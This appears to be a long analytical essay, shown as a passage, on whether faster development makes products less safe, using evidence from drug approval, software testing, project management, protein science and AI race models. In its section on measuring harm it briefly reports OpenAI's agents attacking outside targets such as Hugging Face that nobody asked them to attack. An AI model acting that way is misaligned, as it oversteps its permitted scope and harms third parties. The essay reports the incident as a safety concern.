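# Does Faster Development Make Products Less Safe? Evidence from Drugs, Software, Engineering and Frontier AI

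## What counts as faster and as less safe

People have long asked whether faster development makes products less safe in medicine, engineering and software, and more recently in artificial intelligence. The usual assumption is that it does, because people in a hurry skip checks that would have caught faults before they reached users. The opposite view also has serious defenders, especially in software, where many engineers believe that the teams that release most often also cause the fewest failures.

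The assumption that faster development is less safe now has considerable influence on the politics of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm have time to keep up.

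*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the reactions. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, saying that safety measures are worth their significant costs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that incentives and legal liability already give each company reason to train its models at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said of innovation and safety: "You can definitely have both at the same time." Huang wants the US to develop AI as fast as it can, but the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. The disagreement is over whether a company that speeds up will in practice ship dangerous products, which nobody here defends.

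People use the word "speed" for several different things, including punctual operation and quick development. In Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, offered airlines as a model, saying that an airline succeeds when it runs on time and does not crash. His example is about punctual operation, and an airline can run on time even if its aircraft took many years to design.

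### Four things people call speed

Development time is the time from the start of work on a product to its release. A company can shorten it by working better or by settling for less evidence before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts less evidence under accelerated approval, a route to market for drugs that treat serious conditions. Patients get these drugs sooner because the agency approves them on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

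Review time is how long a regulator or internal reviewer takes to decide whether a finished product may be released. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees and the FDA aims to meet review deadlines. The goals, listed in FDA's *Priority Review*, are six months for a priority drug and ten for a standard one. Priority designation changes neither the length of the clinical trials nor the standard of evidence. A drug can spend a decade in development and still count as "fast" because its review took four months less. The FDA acknowledges in *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review* that its four faster routes cause confusion because each implies speed. A newer program, the National Priority Voucher, shortens review further, and Foster notes in *FDA compresses drug review timelines in new national priority initiative* that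 it has already raised questions about safety.

Release cadence, or how often new versions reach users, is a poor guide to how long anyone worked on each version. If four teams each spend twelve months on a product and start three months apart, the company releases something every quarter even though each product took a year. In software, the standard measures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google Cloud. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines deployment frequency as the number of deployments in a period. DORA's change lead time runs from when a programmer commits a change to the shared code until the change is live. Most of the thinking and writing happens before the commit, so a change with a short lead time may still have taken a long time to develop.

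Finally, a team can do the same work sooner. *Mission possible* (Toste-Karayan, 2005) gives the Project Management Institute's (PMI) definitions of two ways to do this. "Crashing" means adding people or overtime, which mostly costs money. "Fast tracking" means overlapping stages that normally run in sequence, such as design and construction, which often leads to rework and usually raises risk. One practitioner in PMI's *On the right track* says that overlapping almost always increases risk. Toste-Karayan used both methods on a $35 million technology project whose customer allowed a third of the estimated time, and reports that the project met its deadline and every quality standard. She also negotiated an extra week for testing, and warns that people who compress a schedule often overlook quality checks.

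That extra week involves two quantities that can change under any of the four, the testing window and schedule pressure. The testing window is the time testers have with a product before its release. Schedule pressure means having less time than the people doing the work think it needs, so a two-year project can be under more pressure than a two-week one. Much of the evidence on haste is about schedule pressure or testing windows, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about development time.

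The proposals for AI mix several of these. Amodei asks companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, which lengthens development, and asks that outside evaluators confirm the result, which adds review. Huamani reports that Elon Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, which concerns only review. But Amodei's main demand is about how fast capabilities rise from one model to the next across a whole industry, which has no exact counterpart in the record of a single drug or ship. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain capabilities from progress in developing them safely and from the ability to evaluate the risk. Restraint makes a given model safer only if somebody uses the time to develop capabilities more safely or to evaluate the risk better.

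Altman gives another reason for slowing down. After a security breach by OpenAI's own agents, he said that pacing may be necessary to give society time "to harden around" new capabilities (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A model does less damage if the people it could harm have prepared, even if its faults are unchanged.

### What goes wrong, and how people count it

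An escaped defect is a fault that testing missed and users encountered. Software teams track a similar measure, DORA's change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, typically to undo the change or urgently repair it. These failures are easy to count and common enough to analyse, but the rate doesn't account for severity, so a broken menu counts as much as a leak of medical records.

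Drug researchers more often count post-market safety events: withdrawals from sale, safety alerts, and new boxed (or "black-box") warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a label. These events are decisions about a drug, usually made after reports of harm, so they measure harm only indirectly. A regulator may act early, after a handful of cases, or late, after hundreds.

People care most about accidents and deaths, but these are rare, which makes them hard to use as a measure of safety. Suppose a type of rocket has flown thirty times without a loss. The usual 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of flights, or about one in ten. A hurried program and a patient one could therefore both have no losses even if one were several times more dangerous than the other.

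Quality and safety are also different. Quality is how well a product does what its users want, and safety is whether it harms them or anyone else. An app that crashes twice a day may hurt no one, while a drug that works as its makers hoped can still damage the liver. In the AI breach that alarmed Altman, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity test when they attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei grants that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe. Counting injuries would miss this incident, and counting defects would give it no more weight than a typing error. Evidence that fast teams ship fewer bugs is therefore evidence about safety only to the extent that those bugs are the kind that hurt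 people.

It also matters whether failures are counted per release or per year. Suppose a team goes from ten releases a year, with one in ten failing, to forty, with one in twenty failing. Its failure rate halves, but its users see two failures a year instead of one. Whether they are worse off depends on how bad each failure is, which ratios such as the change fail rate don't measure.

### Why fast and slow products are hard to compare

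Comparing the harm done by quickly and slowly developed products can be misleading because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both speed and safety.

Complexity is the most common factor that affects both development time and safety. A mainframe travel-booking system takes longer to build than a mobile app for ordering food, and it has more ways to fail. Comparing the two makes slow development look dangerous. Harvey warns against this comparison and recommends measuring one application at a time. Safety problems can also slow development. If testers find a serious fault and the release is delayed as a result, the records will show both a long development time and a serious fault.

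Urgency biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making expedited drugs look less safe even if speed does no harm. According to FDA guidance, the agency's expedited programs are for drugs that address unmet need in serious or life-threatening conditions. Patients with these conditions are sicker to begin with, and doctors accept harsher side effects from a cancer drug than from a hay-fever pill. However, a drug can also qualify for priority review because it eliminates or substantially reduces a side effect that limits treatment. Some drugs are therefore reviewed faster because they are safer, and an analyst cannot assume the direction of the selection bias.

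The number of harms reported for a drug depends partly on exposure, meaning how many people take it and how long it has been on the market. If two drugs each cause a serious reaction in one patient out of 10,000, and two million people take one while 20,000 take the other, doctors will see about 200 reactions to the first and two to the second. A drug that reaches the market a year sooner will also have an extra year of reports by any given date. Comparisons therefore need to count harm per patient over equal periods.

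Differences in detection are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many faults went unseen. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access and have them report incidents, among other tasks. A company that admits such a team will probably disclose more incidents than a rival that admits nobody, even if the rival has more of them. If the company with evaluators is also the slower one, the public record will make slower development look more dangerous. In medicine, by contrast, the bias can make faster development look more dangerous, because accelerated approval obliges companies to run further trials, which find more side effects.

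### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical model derives behaviour from assumptions, such as what rivals gain by finishing first. It can show that a race could erode safety and under what conditions it would not, but it cannot establish whether real companies meet those conditions or how large the effect is.

Experiments address confounding by randomly assigning some participants less time, so complexity and urgency differ between the groups only by chance. But participants usually work for minutes or hours on small tasks, without a test department or any risk to their careers, so the results may not apply to a three-year project involving a thousand people.

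In a natural experiment, something unrelated to a product's quality changes how fast it is handled. A legal deadline can do this if it hurries decisions that would otherwise have come later. Natural experiments offer the best hope of seeing cause and effect in real products, but they work only if the cause of the hurry is unrelated to quality, which researchers can make plausible but seldom prove. The results also apply only to the kind of speed that changed, so a study of review deadlines does not show what happens when a company halves its development time.

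Product records, such as registers of drug withdrawals or ship losses, cover real harm on a large scale, but all four obstacles above apply to them. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors, such as the disease a drug treats, but not for how difficult its chemistry turned out to be.

Surveys can measure things that no register records, such as whether engineers felt rushed or skipped a test. DORA's work relies largely on them. DORA says it found in 2015 that high performers did well on both speed and stability, and Harvey writes that the two go together for most teams. IBM, which describes the data as survey answers and automatic measurements from thousands of teams, says the results "proved" that speed and stability can go hand in hand. The results show that some teams manage both, but not what would happen if a manager told an average team to release twice as often, because a team's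 skill may explain both its speed and its stability. When one person reports both the speed and the failures, a generally good opinion of the team can also make the two answers correlate.

Accident investigations provide the most detailed evidence. Investigators read the memos, interview the engineers and can sometimes trace a fatal decision to a deadline. But hurried projects that ended well get no inquiry, so these reports can't be used to calculate how often hurry leads to harm. Toste-Karayan's account has the opposite problem, because it describes a success and comes from the manager who won awards for it. Both kinds of account can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

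### The costs of delay

Even if some form of speed makes products less safe, slower development is not necessarily better overall. For example, if a hypothetical drug saves 1,200 lives a year, cutting its review from ten months to six would save about 400 people. If the shorter review also missed a side effect that killed 50 patients before anyone noticed, the drug would be less safe, but the public would still be better off by about 350 lives. Public argument tends to undercount the people who die waiting for a drug because they are harder to identify than the people it harms.

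Amodei wants AI to slow down, though he feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the value of extra time depends on what people can do with it. He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because people could learn little about the risks from the weak models of that time. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (making models act as people intend), could greatly reduce the danger. This is an informed judgement, but nobody has measured the effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, safeguard and test their systems, which means a slow company could still be less careful than a fast one.

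Others think the weighing is easy. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would very probably resume it. In the drug example, both sides of the comparison are measured in lives, and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. Grace's conclusion depends on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, which we cannot estimate from the safety records of ordinary products.

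## What theory predicts about speed and safety

Faster development could make products more dangerous if testers have less time, approvers lower their standards, people cut corners for a reward, overlapping stages remove feedback, or hurried workers make mistakes. It could make them safer if developers get feedback sooner or change less at a time. Each of these mechanisms would leave a different pattern in the data, so records of fast and slow products are easier to interpret if researchers know the mechanisms beforehand. Most of them apply to only some of what people call speed.

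### How speed could do harm

Testing usually comes last, so delays at any earlier stage reduce the time left for it. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks wrote that when a team falls behind, its task tends to shrink through "hasty design and incomplete testing" whether or not anyone decides to cut it. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had set aside half their time for testing, though most ended up spending that much. If short testing periods cause harm, then as testing time shrinks, testers should find fewer faults and more should reach users, even among products with the same development time.

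Faster review can also make products less safe by lowering the standard for approval. Suppose a regulator has six months instead of ten to review each drug. If it refuses every drug about which it still has serious questions, patients get fewer new drugs, but the ones they get need not be more dangerous. If it approves the doubtful ones anyway, approvals should bunch just before the deadline, and those late approvals should lead to more harm than earlier approvals of similar drugs. The files should also show that reviewers had open questions when they approved the drugs, whereas a short test leaves faults that nobody suspected.

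People may also skip a check they have time for, because they earn a bonus for finishing early or want to beat a rival. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, for example, modelled scientists who rush their work because they fear a competitor will publish first. If rewards are the cause, harm should increase with the size of the prize and the number of rivals, even when the deadline stays the same. The harm should also be greatest in qualities that buyers can't inspect before paying.

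Overlapping the stages of a project, which project managers call fast tracking, can cause harm by removing feedback. If a shipyard starts cutting steel before the designers finish their drawings, a late change to the design leaves the builders with parts that don't fit. Harm should therefore depend more on how much the stages overlapped than on how long the whole project took, since two ships that each took three years to build could differ greatly in overlap. If overlap caused the harm, investigators should find a lot of rework, and faults where parts from different stages meet.

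Finally, people in a hurry make more mistakes. They misread a gauge, forget a step or settle for the first design that seems to work. Brooks compared the result to an omelette cooked on too high a heat, burnt in one place and raw in another. Hurry can cause these mistakes even if the product gets a full test afterwards and nobody has a bad incentive. Errors per task should rise with schedule pressure, and both testers and users should find more faults.

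### How speed could help

Frequent releases can bring faster feedback. A programmer who hears about a fault the next day still remembers the code, but a year later other code may depend on the mistake. If fast teams are safer because of this feedback, they should repair faults sooner after introducing them, and their failure rates should fall from one release to the next. Teams that ignore the reports should see no benefit. But much of the feedback comes from users who run into the faults, which is far less acceptable when a drug damages the liver than when a software menu doesn't work.

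Teams that release often also tend to make smaller changes, which are easier to review and undo. If a release containing ten changes fails, engineers have to consider ten changes and 45 pairs that might have clashed, whereas a release containing one change leaves them only that change to check. If only size matters, releases of the same size should fail equally often however often a team ships, and a team that begins shipping large changes every week should see no improvement.

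### Testing time and the faults that remain

In 1979 Goel and Okumoto published a simple model of how testing removes faults from software. It assumes that a product starts with *a* faults and that testers find them at a rate proportional to the number left. After *t* weeks they will have found a(1 − e^(−bt)) faults on average, and a·e^(−bt) will remain. The constant *b* measures how quickly testing finds any given fault. Suppose that *a* is 100 and that *b* is 0.1 a week with the usual effort:

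| Plan | Calculation | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| One release, 20 weeks of testing | 100·e^(−0.1×20) | 13.5 |
| One release, 10 weeks | 100·e^(−0.1×10) | 36.8 |
| One release, 10 weeks, doubled effort (b = 0.2) | 100·e^(−0.2×10) | 13.5 |
| Four releases of 25 faults, one after another, 5 weeks each | 4 × 25·e^(−0.1×5) | 60.7 |
| Four overlapping releases of 25 faults, 20 weeks each | 4 × 25·e^(−0.1×20) | 13.5 |

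Halving the testing window nearly triples the number of defects that testing misses, unless the company also doubles its effort. Testing finds 9.5 defects in the first week but only 1.4 in the twentieth, so cutting a week from a short test leaves many more defects undiscovered than cutting a week from a long one.

Users can get a new version every five weeks under either of the last two plans. But the overlapping plan has several versions in testing at once, as Mozilla's pipeline for its Firefox browser does, so each version still gets 20 weeks of testing.

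The overlapping plan may take more effort. If testing a quarter of the product takes as much effort as testing all of it, the company needs four times the usual effort while four versions are in testing. If testing a quarter takes only a quarter of the effort, the company could put its whole test team on each small release in turn. Then *b* would be 0.4, and testing each release for five weeks would again leave 13.5 faults in total. In the model, the number of faults left depends on how much testing each fault gets, so cadence and overlap matter only if they change that amount.

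The model also helps distinguish short testing from hurried programming. With 100 faults and ten weeks of testing, testers find 63 and leave 37. If hurried programmers introduce 150 faults but testing still lasts 20 weeks, testers find 130 and leave 20. Both cases leave users with more faults than 20 weeks of testing on 100 faults would, but testers find fewer faults than usual when testing is short and many more when programming is hurried.

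Real testing breaks several of the model's assumptions. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, applied the model to four releases at Tandem, whose customers expected its computers never to go down. The model assumes that each repair is perfect and that nobody adds code during the test. At Tandem, repairs introduced new faults, which retesting was less likely to catch, and programmers often added code throughout. Products under schedule pressure also tended to have more faults, so *a* can depend on how much people hurried.

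Even so, the predictions were close. Wood's models predicted 33 remaining defects for the first release, 33 for the second and third together, and 10 for the fourth. Customers found 34, 28 and 9 in the first year after release. But Wood had to adjust the data or the method for each release, which makes the close match less impressive. Early estimates could also be far off. Seven weeks into testing the third release, one version of the model estimated 5,000 total defects, when the right figure was about 100.

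Wood also found that *t* had to be execution time, the hours that computers spent running the tests, because calendar time didn't give credible results. A company with more test machines can therefore shorten its schedule without testing less, so a study that records only development time won't show whether a shorter schedule meant less testing.

A close fit doesn't prove that the Goel-Okumoto model describes what happened. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) tested whether one statistical procedure could recover the shape of the true fault curve from simulated test histories. In a difficult set of 200 histories, the procedure gave a definite answer for only 22 and got 11 of those wrong. I would use the model to see which way a change in testing should push the results, but I wouldn't rely on it to forecast how many faults a particular product will have.

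### When extra effort doesn't help

The most important assumption about speed is that a company can double its effort without loss. According to Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the project, and they need to coordinate with everyone else. A team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so growing from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. Some work can't be divided at all, and Brooks thought debugging was especially hard to divide because much of it has to be done in sequence.

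He gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, with a milestone each month. The team reaches the first milestone a month late, and the manager adds two people. An experienced worker trains them for a month, which takes three person-months that were not in the plan. The team must also divide the work again and lengthen system testing. With one month left, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined.

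Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and a company that adds testers early may do much better than it predicts. But even a moderate loss of efficiency matters. If doubling the staff raises *b* from 0.1 to only 0.15, rather than 0.2, ten weeks of testing leave 22.3 faults instead of 13.5.

*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated an earlier study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using four different analysis tools, and found lower productivity in larger teams with all four. This is some evidence of diminishing returns to team size, but larger teams may have harder projects, and the correlation can't show that adding people to a late project delays it further.

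AI agents could change these predictions, because they add effort without adding people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that five engineers with frontier agents can match fifty without them. It also argues that agents make large teams less efficient, because each person has to integrate more output from everyone else. If that is right, a company could double its automated tests fairly easily, but the people who interpret the results would still be a bottleneck.

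### Racing to the precipice

So far we have taken the amount of testing as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much safety a team would choose if it wanted to build a powerful AI before its rivals did.

In one model of a race to build AI, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 after any disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little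 by reducing safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, the probability that its AI would succeed. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team values its own success at *e* more than a rival's, so taking the win from a rival is worth *se* to it on average. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

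Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

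More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities usually increases it too. If everyone knows the capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to beat the runner-up. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so it can be careful when far ahead, but a close race is very dangerous. Information sometimes reduces the risk, however. For two teams with enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if they know everyone's capabilities and 78 percent if they know only their own.

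In the model, when teams know only their own capability, the more capable ones take more precautions and still finish first, while the least capable take the most risk. Similarly, participants who were behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often. A survey of the model's teams would therefore find that the fastest were the safest, much as DORA's surveys find in software, even though competition had made most of them less careful. Researchers could not tell from that correlation whether slowing the race would help.

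### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome depend partly on luck. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so most races are safer when all teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

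Teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as capabilities move further ahead of safety. The model's two main strategies are racing and pacing, where pacing means that the leader pauses to let safety catch up. Of these, firms can sustain only racing when the hazard is low, only pacing when it is high, and either one in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

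*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, studies two firms that can't restart once they stop. If each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection doesn't always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each one to wait for the other to stop first.

Other authors disagree about whether a shared danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would harm both sides, so it cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting, and fear of coming second decides which they choose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest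 could lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement turns on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. If it does, the danger doesn't cancel out, because a country faces more of it by racing than by waiting.

Development can become both faster and safer even in a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It can also reduce the risk when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it increases the risk when there are many.

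*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the benefit of slowing down between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common limit on research, the companies would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The 4 percent depends heavily on another assumption, that a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds.

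Gan's model usefully distinguishes two dangers. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and state hazard comes from each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Slower development gives safety research more time before each step, but it also adds months of exposure. If there is no step hazard and the state hazard is the same at every capability level, slowing down makes a catastrophe during the development period more likely, because exposure lasts longer and safety knowledge grows no faster. This result leaves out any danger after that period, which Gan assumes to be zero.

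## Experiments on time pressure and races to be first

Researchers can test whether hurry causes mistakes by giving some people less time than others, or by rewarding them for finishing early. Psychologists usually find a speed-accuracy trade-off, meaning that people who decide faster tend to decide worse. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) notes that even ants and bumblebees show this trade-off. It also describes the Yerkes-Dodson law, an early twentieth-century idea that some pressure improves performance and too much damages it.

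Skill seems to change the trade-off between speed and quality. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments from several fields. Novice golfers putted less accurately when told to play fast, but experts putted more accurately. Chess players chose worse moves when short of time, though masters' moves suffered less. In a study of 179 professional auditors, time pressure made them more efficient (more useful results per hour) but less effective (fewer useful results in total). A product's users depend on effectiveness, because a fault that testers missed can still hurt someone, however quickly they found other faults.

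### Software testers with a reason to hurry

Mäntylä and colleagues ran an experiment with 54 students at Aalto University in Finland. The students read a program's specification, wrote test cases for the program, and listed defects in the specification, such as contradictory or missing requirements. One session was about a cash machine and the other was about a web shop. Students worked under time pressure in one session and without it in the other, which gave 97 observations.

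The experimenters created time pressure by multiplying each student's marks by a number that fell with every minute taken. The number was 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, 1 for 45 minutes and 0.2 for 85 minutes. The marks at stake were at most 3.6 percent of the course total.

| Average per student and session | With time pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
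| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.33 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The gains in efficiency were large, at 36 percent for defects and 43 percent for test cases, and are very unlikely to be due to chance. The hurried students' test cases were also just as good. The averages imply that these students took about 45 minutes, while the others took a little over an hour.

Students under time pressure found 9 percent fewer defects, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.6 standard deviations to an increase of 0.2.

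A rise in defects found per hour doesn't show that anyone tested better. If testers find faults fastest at the start, as in the Goel-Okumoto model, a shorter test will yield more defects per hour.

Students who spent longer found more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that time pressure reduced the number found only because students had less time, not because it made them worse at finding defects. If so, a company could make up for the loss with more testers. In *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013) examined this in an experiment with 130 people. Testers with restricted time each found fewer defects but more per hour. According to Kuutila and colleagues, a group of hurried testers could find 71 percent more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates. That figure is uncertain because the two groups worked in unequal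 settings.

Experience may change the effect of time pressure, as it did in golf. In the 2014 experiment, students who had worked in software found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without pressure, while students who had not found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08), and other measures of knowledge showed less of a pattern.

These results provide little evidence about severe faults, because the experimenters counted defects without grading their severity. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, and nobody's job was at risk. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend only moderate time pressure, for limited periods, on straightforward tasks where quantity matters. They advise against it for complex work that has to be exactly right, such as programming an encryption algorithm. A lot of safety-critical work is more like that than like the students'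 task.

### Other studies of hurried software work

Kuutila and colleagues selected 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering from 5,414 sources. Their main tally used only experiments and company data with measured outcomes. Seven papers found that pressure improved efficiency, two found that it did so up to a point, and two found that it reduced efficiency. Nine papers found that pressure reduced quality, and three found that it improved quality.

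The three exceptions are weak. Two of them, including the test-case scores in the table above, found practically no effect (p-values above 0.9), and the third rests on a simple correlation in company data. But the tally counts only the direction of each result, not its strength, and some of the evidence on the majority side is weak too. One study of 31 company projects linked schedule pressure to more defects with a p-value of 0.4, which means chance could easily produce a link that strong. The company studies also compare projects that may differ in much more than their deadlines. The tally is decent evidence that pressure tends to reduce quality, but it doesn't show by how much.

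Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people have, or use, less time. In an experiment by Topi and colleagues, participants wrote database queries with different amounts of time. Those with less time worked no faster, and on the simple tasks they got clearly fewer queries right. The experimenters thought participants had no good way to speed up this kind of work.

Other experiments in the review suggest that pressure can improve judgement. In one, participants under time pressure were more willing to report bad news about a project. In another, they were less inclined to continue a software project that was failing. In a third, people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were both short of time and required to justify their choice in writing. All three behaviours would make products safer if they carried over to companies, and the third result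 suggests that requiring people to explain their decisions can offset some of the effects of haste.

Short experiments also miss one of the main ways hurry could do harm, which is by leading teams to skip checks. The students in Finland had to review the specification because that was the task, but a real team can drop a review. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75 percent cited time pressure as an obstacle to holding them. In interviews for another study, developers said that under schedule pressure they cut back on testing individual pieces of code. If companies mostly respond to deadlines by skipping checks, laboratory results will understate the damage.

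### Competing with a rival

A rival creates a different kind of time pressure from a deadline, because finishing on time is worth less if someone else has already finished. Larger samples take longer to collect, so a scientist who fears a competitor has a reason to collect less data. Tiokhin and Derex tested this with a laboratory game in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019). Participants had to guess a hidden fact and could choose how much evidence to gather first. Some earned a reward for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a competitor who guessed correctly before them. Those with a competitor gathered less evidence and were right less often.

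In the AI-race experiment mentioned earlier, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which also suggests that rivalry makes people take risks. But the designer of such a game decides how dangerous the unsafe option is, so the results can show what tempts people to take a risk but not how much danger a real developer would add by hurrying.

### Why a scientist would publish too early

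The most thorough evidence on racing outside laboratory experiments comes from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether competition to publish first makes this work worse.

They start with a model in which two scientists independently work on the same project. Each one chooses how long to let the project mature, *m*, before publishing. Its quality, Q(m), increases with time, but ever more slowly. The project's value is its quality multiplied by its potential, *P*, meaning how important the result would be to other scientists. Any value is worth less the later it comes, at a discount rate *r*. A scientist with no rival publishes when

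Q′(m)/Q(m) = r

The left side is the rate at which more work improves the project, and the right side is the cost of waiting.

Now suppose that a rival is also working on the project with probability *g*, and began at an unknown time up to Δ years earlier or later. The winner gets a share θ₁ of the project's value and the runner-up gets a smaller share θ₂. Hill and Stein show that each scientist then publishes when

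Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(θ₁ − θ₂) / (Δ[2θ₁ − g(θ₁ − θ₂)])

The added term is the expected loss from the rival finishing first during the delay. It gives both scientists a reason to publish sooner, which makes the work worse. The term grows if a rival is more likely, if the winner takes more of the credit, or if rivals tend to start close together. It disappears if first and second place receive equal credit, which is why some journals promise to treat a paper no differently when a competitor has just published the same result.

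Suppose, for illustration, that quality after *m* years is 1 − e^(−m), the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the winner gets twice the runner-up's share, and Δ is one year. A scientist who is sure there is no rival works for 2.4 years and reaches 91 percent of the best possible quality. If the chance of a rival is 50 percent, the time falls to 1.6 years and quality to 80 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the time falls to 1.3 years and quality to 72 percent.

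The potential *P* appears in neither condition, so an important project gets less time only because it attracts more rivals, which raises *g*. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important questions.

### The Protein Data Bank

Testing this prediction requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how interesting a result is, and few fields have one. Structural biology does because scientists deposit the structures they determine in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Most of them use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern.

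The archive scores each structure on how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside while fitting it, and how many parts of the protein chain bend at unrealistic angles. It calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined the scores into one index for 20,434 newly solved proteins.

They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations using only what scientists knew in advance, such as the organism and how many papers already discussed the protein. They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a nearly identical protein when the first team's version became public. They measured development time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out crystal growth, which can be the longest stage and also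 affects quality.

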